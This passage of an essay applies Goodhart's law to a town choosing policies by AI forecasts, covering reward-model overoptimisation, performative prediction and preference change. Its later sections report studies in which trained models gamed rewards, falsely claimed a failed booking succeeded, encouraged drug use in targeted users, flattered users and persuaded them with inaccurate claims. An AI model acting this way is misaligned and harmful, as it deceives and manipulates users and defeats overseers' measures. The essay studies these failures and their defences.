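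The council would be disappointed in both cases, but it would still have chosen well, because under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as probably the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. That correction can change the decision when some scores are more reliable than others. A plan that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.0, so it is a better choice than the plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 4.

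The disappointment grows with the number of plans the council compares. With equal variances, the higher-scoring of two plans on average scores about 0.8 and is worth 0.4, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. A town deciding only whether to close one street should therefore expect much less disappointment than a town that lets an AI generate many options.

### When the top score is an accident

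Normally distributed errors are almost never ten times their usual size, but real errors can be. A clerk might enter one plan's shop income in cents instead of euros, which would make it look a hundred times larger. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose true values still follow the normal distribution, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1 in x² for any x above 1. About one plan in 100 then has an error above 10, while a true value above 10 almost never occurs. A score above 10 is therefore nearly always due to the error, and plans that score that high have an average true value of about 0.2. For scores above 100, the average is about 0.02.

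*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that a plan's true value and the error in its score are independent, that true values have a finite average, and that errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true values. Under these assumptions, as the council raises the score it demands, the expected true value of the plans that pass approaches the average for all plans, which the council could get by choosing at random. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising instead.

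The assumption that value and error are independent is doubtful, because the most harmful plans may be the ones that distort the measure most. Closing the clinic lowers the injury count but leaves injured people untreated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lets value and error depend on each other. In its heavy-tailed example, true values average 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors tend to occur where true value is low. As the required score rises, the expected true value falls towards 0, the lowest possible value. For one setting of the example, the paper's formula gives an average true value of about 0.0001 for plans that score above 100.

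Even normally distributed errors can make selection harmful if they are large and negatively correlated with true value. The plan that scored 3 had an expected value of 0.6 when errors had four times the variance of true values. If the correlation between value and error is also −0.75, the plan's expected value drops to −0.75, which is worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for normally distributed errors, in which the goal keeps rising, requires true values to vary more than errors do.

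Nobody knows how heavy the tails would be for a town's welfare measure. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer) and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. They also warn that future rewards may be different. An upper limit on the reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Answers about life satisfaction stop at 10, and a yes/no verdict can't go beyond yes, so both have this protection. But a short scale can hide a disaster, such as a fire that kills twenty people. A town could avoid this by capping only the top of its scale, so that large losses still count in full.

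### Forecasting a score and choosing by it

An AI rewarded only for accurate forecasts gets no extra reward when the welfare measure W is high. It has to predict the errors in W, but it isn't rewarded for choosing plans that cause them.

Accuracy training still has a smaller Goodhart problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of the law. A model overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples. The score on past questions is a proxy for accuracy on future ones, and a model can raise it by memorising answers. A developer can check for this by testing the model on questions that resolve after training ends.

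The larger problem appears once the council adopts whichever plan has the highest forecast. Better forecasting narrows the gap between the forecast and W, so the council is less likely to choose a plan just because the AI overrated it. But it doesn't narrow the gap between W and welfare, and may make that gap more harmful. Suppose closing the clinic would lower the injury count. A poor forecaster might miss this, but an excellent one would predict it and put the plan at the top of the list. This can happen even if the AI has no preference for closing the clinic, because the council's rule selects the plan.

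### How learned rewards fail under pressure

Developers of language models have measured this kind of failure in detail. They often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller ones.

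The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. When a language model wrote n answers and kept the one that the smaller reward model liked best, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after experiments that selected from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results.

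Regressional error can't explain the fall, at least under the assumptions used for the score of 3, because expected value would always rise with the score if that were the only error. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant. For example, longer answers might be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model keeps adding words after they stop helping.

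Recent experiments have found the same problem with AI judges that follow written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge providing the reward. On a separate set of questions, that judge's score climbed to 72%. A stronger judge from another company marked the same answers, and its score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together, though it could have made new mistakes as the answers changed.

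The clearest evidence of damage comes from a task with known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a legal-reasoning model cut its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test examples. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by 86 words on average. Accuracy didn't rise before it fell, at least at the checkpoints reported. On a smaller test set, it fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the reward went up.

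*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, however, that selecting for an imperfect reward does no harm if the reward overstates every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks them correctly. The damage depends on whether the error grows as selection proceeds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and describes reward hacking as optimisation pressure building up on the bias. Human evaluators presumably have such biases too. If they slightly overrate long reports, an AI that selects plans for their approval will learn to write long reports.

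Most of these experiments test whether a learned imitation of a judge survives optimisation, which is only part of what the town needs to know. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup omits any mismatch between people's recorded choices and what they really want. The results apply directly to an AI that learns from a few thousand past rulings and then chooses plans by its own estimate of the next ruling. They are less informative about real evaluators, who might notice the padding that the imitation wrongly scored highly, or might have weaknesses that have not shown up in any imitation.

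### Protecting the measure

Hanson foresaw a problem like the closed clinic. Speculators would approve a policy that raised measured welfare only by influencing the measurement, so he would not let markets approve proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. For example, if two nations negotiated a treaty under which each gave the other's welfare more weight in its own measure, the elected side of government would decide on the new weights and markets would decide on the rest. This rule addresses the causal variant and should work well for open changes to the formula. But a clinic closure looks like an ordinary budget cut, so somebody would have to notice its effect on the injury count before the rule could be applied.

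Hanson also wants independent measuring agencies, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption. This mainly addresses the adversarial variant. An agency that counted shoppers, for example, could expose shopkeepers who booked their sales elsewhere. Duplication also reduces regressional error. If the council averages four measures with independent errors, each with a variance of 4, the average has an error variance of 1. A score of 3 is then worth 1.5 again instead of 0.6. Errors that all four measures share would remain.

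Abramowicz's lottery partly protects verdicts against adversaries, because nobody knows during trading which evaluator to please. The paving firm could still write a misleading injury report that every possible evaluator would read, so the town should get that report from somebody with no interest in the contract.

A broad measure partly defends against the extremal variant. Hanson argues that a national measure should include every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the best available figures are noisy. The all-night outlet centre would score worse if the formula counted sleep. But each noisy figure can add regressional error and gives adversaries another number to manipulate. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures "follows similar dynamics" to using one.

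Hanson also describes a way to test the formula itself, an idea he credits to Peter McCluskey. Elected representatives would specify a range of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and juries or the legislature would later decide a random sample of them. Speculators would bet on which proposed formula would match those decisions most often, and the government would use the favourite. This could expose a formula that ignored sleep, but only if the hypothetical choices included outcomes as strange and extreme as those optimisation tends to produce.

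### Moving the target and limiting the search

Changing the measure during training makes it harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of the judge's criteria at each training step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. Other developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation diminished over successive rounds, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says the gains in performance diminish too.

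Retraining addresses the extremal variant because the fresh comparisons cover the unusual answers that optimisation has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining does not change regressional error. The town could similarly ask evaluators to judge a sample of the AI's new plans before relying on its forecasts of their verdicts. Futarchy's measure is harder to change, because traders need to know which formula will settle their bets. Hanson would therefore have agencies keep publishing figures for old definitions while bets on them remained open.

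The council can also optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour worked much like stopping the training early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, made by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that held exactly, doubling the improvement available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Based on their theory, they recommend that the distance a model is allowed to move from its starting point grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because going further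 risks over-optimisation. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences.

Such limits mainly address the extremal variant, since typical options stay within the range where the measure has worked before. A council might consider only plans similar to those that other towns have tried, and choose at random from the best tenth. This would rule out some excellent plans as well as the bizarre ones. If the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, a penalty for unusual behaviour may not be enough. Kwa and colleagues show that, in that case, a model could behave normally almost all the time and still get a very high average reward from a few extreme errors in the measure.

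Optimising less gives little protection against the causal variant. Many councils have closed a clinic to save money, so a search limited to ordinary plans could still include the closure, which would lower the injury count.

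## What if the forecast, or the policy it selects, changes the verdict?

Closing a clinic makes the town's injury count unreliable, but residents still mind injuries as much as before. A verdict has a further weakness, because the people who give it can change. Suppose the town asks an AI which of two main-street plans more residents will approve of in ten years. By then, 60% will approve of plan X if it is built. Only 30% would approve of plan Y by today's standards, but living with it would change residents' tastes, and in ten years 80% would approve. An AI that forecasts both ten-year figures perfectly will rank Y first.

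The forecasts are correct, so if building Y is a mistake, the error is in the bridge premise that the town ought to do what its residents will later endorse.

A verdict can change in three ways. A published forecast may sway the evaluator who reads it. A policy may reshape the tastes of everyone who lives with it, as plan Y does. And an AI rewarded for approval may learn to get it by manipulating the people who give it.

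### A forecast that helps itself come true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some predictions make themselves less likely to come true, as when a traffic service announces that a road is clear and drivers then fill it.

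Suppose the town publishes the AI's probability p that an evaluator will approve of closing the street, and the evaluator defers slightly to the forecast. Her chance of approving is q = 0.6 + 0.2p, so a forecast of 50% gives a 70% chance and a forecast of 100% gives an 80% chance. Only a forecast of 75% is still accurate after publication, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. Economists proved in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists as long as the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

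The Brier score doesn't reward the AI for giving it. The expected score is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower is better. When q was fixed, the forecaster could reduce only the first term. Now a higher p also raises q, which shrinks the second term. A forecast of 75% has an expected score of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% gives the evaluator about a 77% chance of approving and has an expected score of 0.1833. The AI therefore does best by exaggerating, and the exaggeration makes approval more likely. (The arithmetic follows a coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper.)

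The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this as a choice between learning and steering. A forecaster can learn what the evaluator thinks, or steer her towards a view that is easier to predict.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a forecast that becomes false once it is published. For yes/no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to an honest one as they like, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, in a model where the user can also audit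 the forecaster.

Betting markets are better than a single forecaster at finding a forecast that stays accurate once it is published. If the price is 0.83 but the evaluator has a 77% chance of approving, traders can profit by selling until the price falls to about 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues find that markets generally settle at or near such a forecast.

But there may be several such forecasts, and accuracy isn't always enough to choose between them. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the first probably saves the bank and the second probably ruins it. The 60% forecast has a worse score, 0.24. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*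 (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it shapes and still have the worst possible score, so a calibration check wouldn't expose the problem.

Repeatedly retraining an adviser on cases it has influenced may not solve the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the result to an echo chamber, in which the data a model helped to create never contradict it, even if another model would have predicted better.

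### Whose standards decide between X and Y

Suppose plan Y closes the street to cars. Residents hate losing their parking, but over the years they come to love the quiet. Most people would probably call that learning. Suppose instead that plan Y fills the street with betting shops, and residents come to approve because many of them have become habitual gamblers. The approval figures are the same in both cases, so the town can't tell from them whether it should welcome the change.

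*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would want it always to show them. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI's actions can change how a person evaluates things, and the developer has to specify which of that person's evaluations count. The paper also shows that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable.

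Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose and find a drawback in each. The table shows six of them applied to the town. We assume that leaving the street alone would win 50% approval by anyone's standards, and that residents who had come to like Y would give X only 40%.

| Standards that count | What the town does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those residents hold at the end | Builds Y | Any way of changing residents is acceptable if they end up approving |
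| Those they hold each year, added up over the years | Builds Y, if tastes shift soon enough | A few bad years can pay for many years of altered approval |
| Today's | Builds X | Today's mistakes may become permanent |
| Those they would have come to hold anyway | Builds X, if tastes would have stayed the same | A plan gets no credit for improving people's standards |
| One set that somebody picks as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
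| Every set at once | Leaves the street alone | One set of standards can block a plan that all the others favour |

The town could also ban any plan that alters tastes, but that might rule out nearly every plan. Or it could count only people's immediate reactions. That would remove the reward for slow manipulation, but it would encourage misleading headlines that get clicks but later lose readers' trust.

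Judging outcomes only by people's current standards doesn't even guarantee that an AI will leave those people as they are. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues place standard reinforcement learning from human feedback closest to the first row, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. They put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in the fifth row.

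L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines the same difficulty in individual lives. It discusses choices, such as having a first child, that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't fully imagine how she will value her life as a mother. She could consult statistics on how satisfied other parents are, but Paul thinks relying on them alone would leave her own point of view out of the decision. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become. Residents could likewise ask whether they want to become people who like plan Y. They can't settle that question with a forecast of 80% approval, although they can learn from it that the change is likely.

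The woman who took a job abroad may be an example of this, because five years away may have made her someone who minds loneliness less.

Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should take a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value each option. If the town ignores the past and gives later standards a weight of w, plan Y scores

30(1 − w) + 80w = 30 + 50w,

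while X scores 60 whatever the weight, because it leaves tastes alone. Y wins if w is above 0.6. Forecasters can supply the 30, the 60 and the 80, but the town has to decide how much its future residents' standards should count against those of the people living there now.

Evidence about how the change happened could help with that decision. After ten years, the town could explain to residents how their tastes had shifted and ask whether they still approve, or let cars back in for a summer and ask again. Residents of the pedestrian street might name something they had learned, such as how badly the traffic had disturbed their sleep. Regular gamblers might find that harder. Anyone who accepts that learning is a better way to change one's mind than forming a habit would then have a good reason to trust the residents' verdict more than the gamblers'.

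### Learning to produce approval

An AI rewarded for approval will tend to find whatever raises approval, and changing the residents' tastes may be easier than improving the street. It could therefore arrive at plan Y even if nobody set out to change tastes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They retrained a small, safety-trained Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to mark the model down for admitting the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

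The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often did no worse on standard tests than before. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another AI helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The researchers had written the vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but doesn't measure how common it is.

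Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write campaign statements, sales pitches and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. After one kind of training, the Llama model's campaign statements beat the untrained version's about 55% of the time. The share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, even though the model had instructions to stay truthful. But disinformation in the same model's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou checked the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

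On questions of value, the simplest way to win approval is to agree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models, which in 48% of cases affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Such an adviser would agree with a shopkeeper that closing the street was unfair, and with a cyclist that keeping it open was unfair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters tend to favour agreement, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training against that reward model then amplifies the model's tendency to agree. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

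Waiting for a later verdict should correct some of this. The traveller with the false booking would find out at the airport, so hindsight ratings like those in RLHS would penalise the lie. A false belief that lasts is harder to catch. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. The researchers could detect only regret that users voiced in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. Those who didn't would still rate the advice as good, no matter when they were asked.

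In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than usual. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward some of the conversations she most wanted to prevent.

### How far an AI can move people

An AI can also change people's minds by arguing with them. The best evidence of how well it does this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

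Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and could earn bonuses for doing well. Practising against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

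The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. So a town shouldn't rely on residents to notice when an adviser's case for a plan is wrong.

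The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on new donations after about four and a half months. A single conversation should therefore sway an evaluator who rules ten years later much less than one who rules the same afternoon. But a town's AI adviser might talk to residents every week for those ten years, and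 the experiments didn't test that.

### Protecting the evaluator

Abramowicz designed his normative markets partly to resist pressure from interest groups. *Why Normative Markets?* (2008) points out that bribing the evaluator isn't enough. Suppose shopkeepers want to keep the street open to cars. The market makes the decision before an evaluator rules, so paying for a favourable ruling would gain them nothing. A bribe could help them only if traders expected it while the market was open, because that expectation would push down the price of closure contracts. The shopkeepers would have to convince traders that they would bribe someone whose name nobody knew yet, in a case that probably wouldn't reach an evaluator at all.

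Peter McCluskey, in his *Book review* of Abramowicz's *Predictocracy*, agrees that the cost of keeping such a promise would reduce interest groups' influence, but he expects some groups to manage it anyway. His stronger objection is that the evaluator will often effectively belong to the interest group already, so nobody needs to bribe her. Plan Y makes this problem worse because, after ten years, it has changed the tastes of most possible evaluators, so picking one at random doesn't help. The town could use evaluators from elsewhere, but they would know less about the street and might not share the town's values.

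Abramowicz's argument also applies only to people who care about the street. A trader who holds 100,000 closure contracts cares about the ruling itself, and could still profit from a bribe after the decision. An AI whose training reward depends on the ruling would be in much the same position.

Keeping the evaluator's name secret should make it harder to bribe or threaten her, but it may do little against a persuasive AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that results are mixed on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes AI more persuasive, while factual detail seems to matter a good deal. An AI that persuades by making many claims could publish them to the whole town and reach the evaluator without knowing who she is.

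The town could instead hide the forecast. If the evaluator never sees p, her chance of approving no longer depends on it, and the Brier score rewards honesty again. But she could still see that the street had closed and infer that the forecast was above 50%. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a stricter version in 2017, which rewards an AI only for answers that nobody reads before the outcome is known. The town might seal one forecast in ten, let the council decide those cases without it, and train the AI only on the sealed forecasts. The AI would have no reason to exaggerate in the forecasts people did read, because those would never affect its reward.

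Sealing forecasts stops them from swaying the evaluator, but it doesn't solve the problem with plan Y. A forecaster can correctly and honestly predict, under seal, that 80% of residents will approve of Y, and the town will still build Y if it picks the plan with the higher forecast approval.

The remedy for plan Y is to judge it by the standards residents held before it was built. The town could record how residents judge a wide range of street plans now, and have later evaluators apply those judgements to what happened. The evaluators would know the results, which today's residents don't, but wouldn't rely on tastes the plan had produced. They might find it hard to set their own tastes aside, so the town could also train a model on today's judgements and use its verdict. That model would have the usual weaknesses of a learned judge when an AI selects plans to score well with it.

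One compromise is to require a majority both by today's standards and by the standards residents will hold after living with the plan. X passes with 60% on each. Y fails because only 30% would approve of it today, and it fails whether it brings betting shops or a quiet street that residents would come to love. In 1780 the same rule would have stopped Parliament from banning the slave trade, even if someone had correctly forecast that later Parliaments would approve of the ban.
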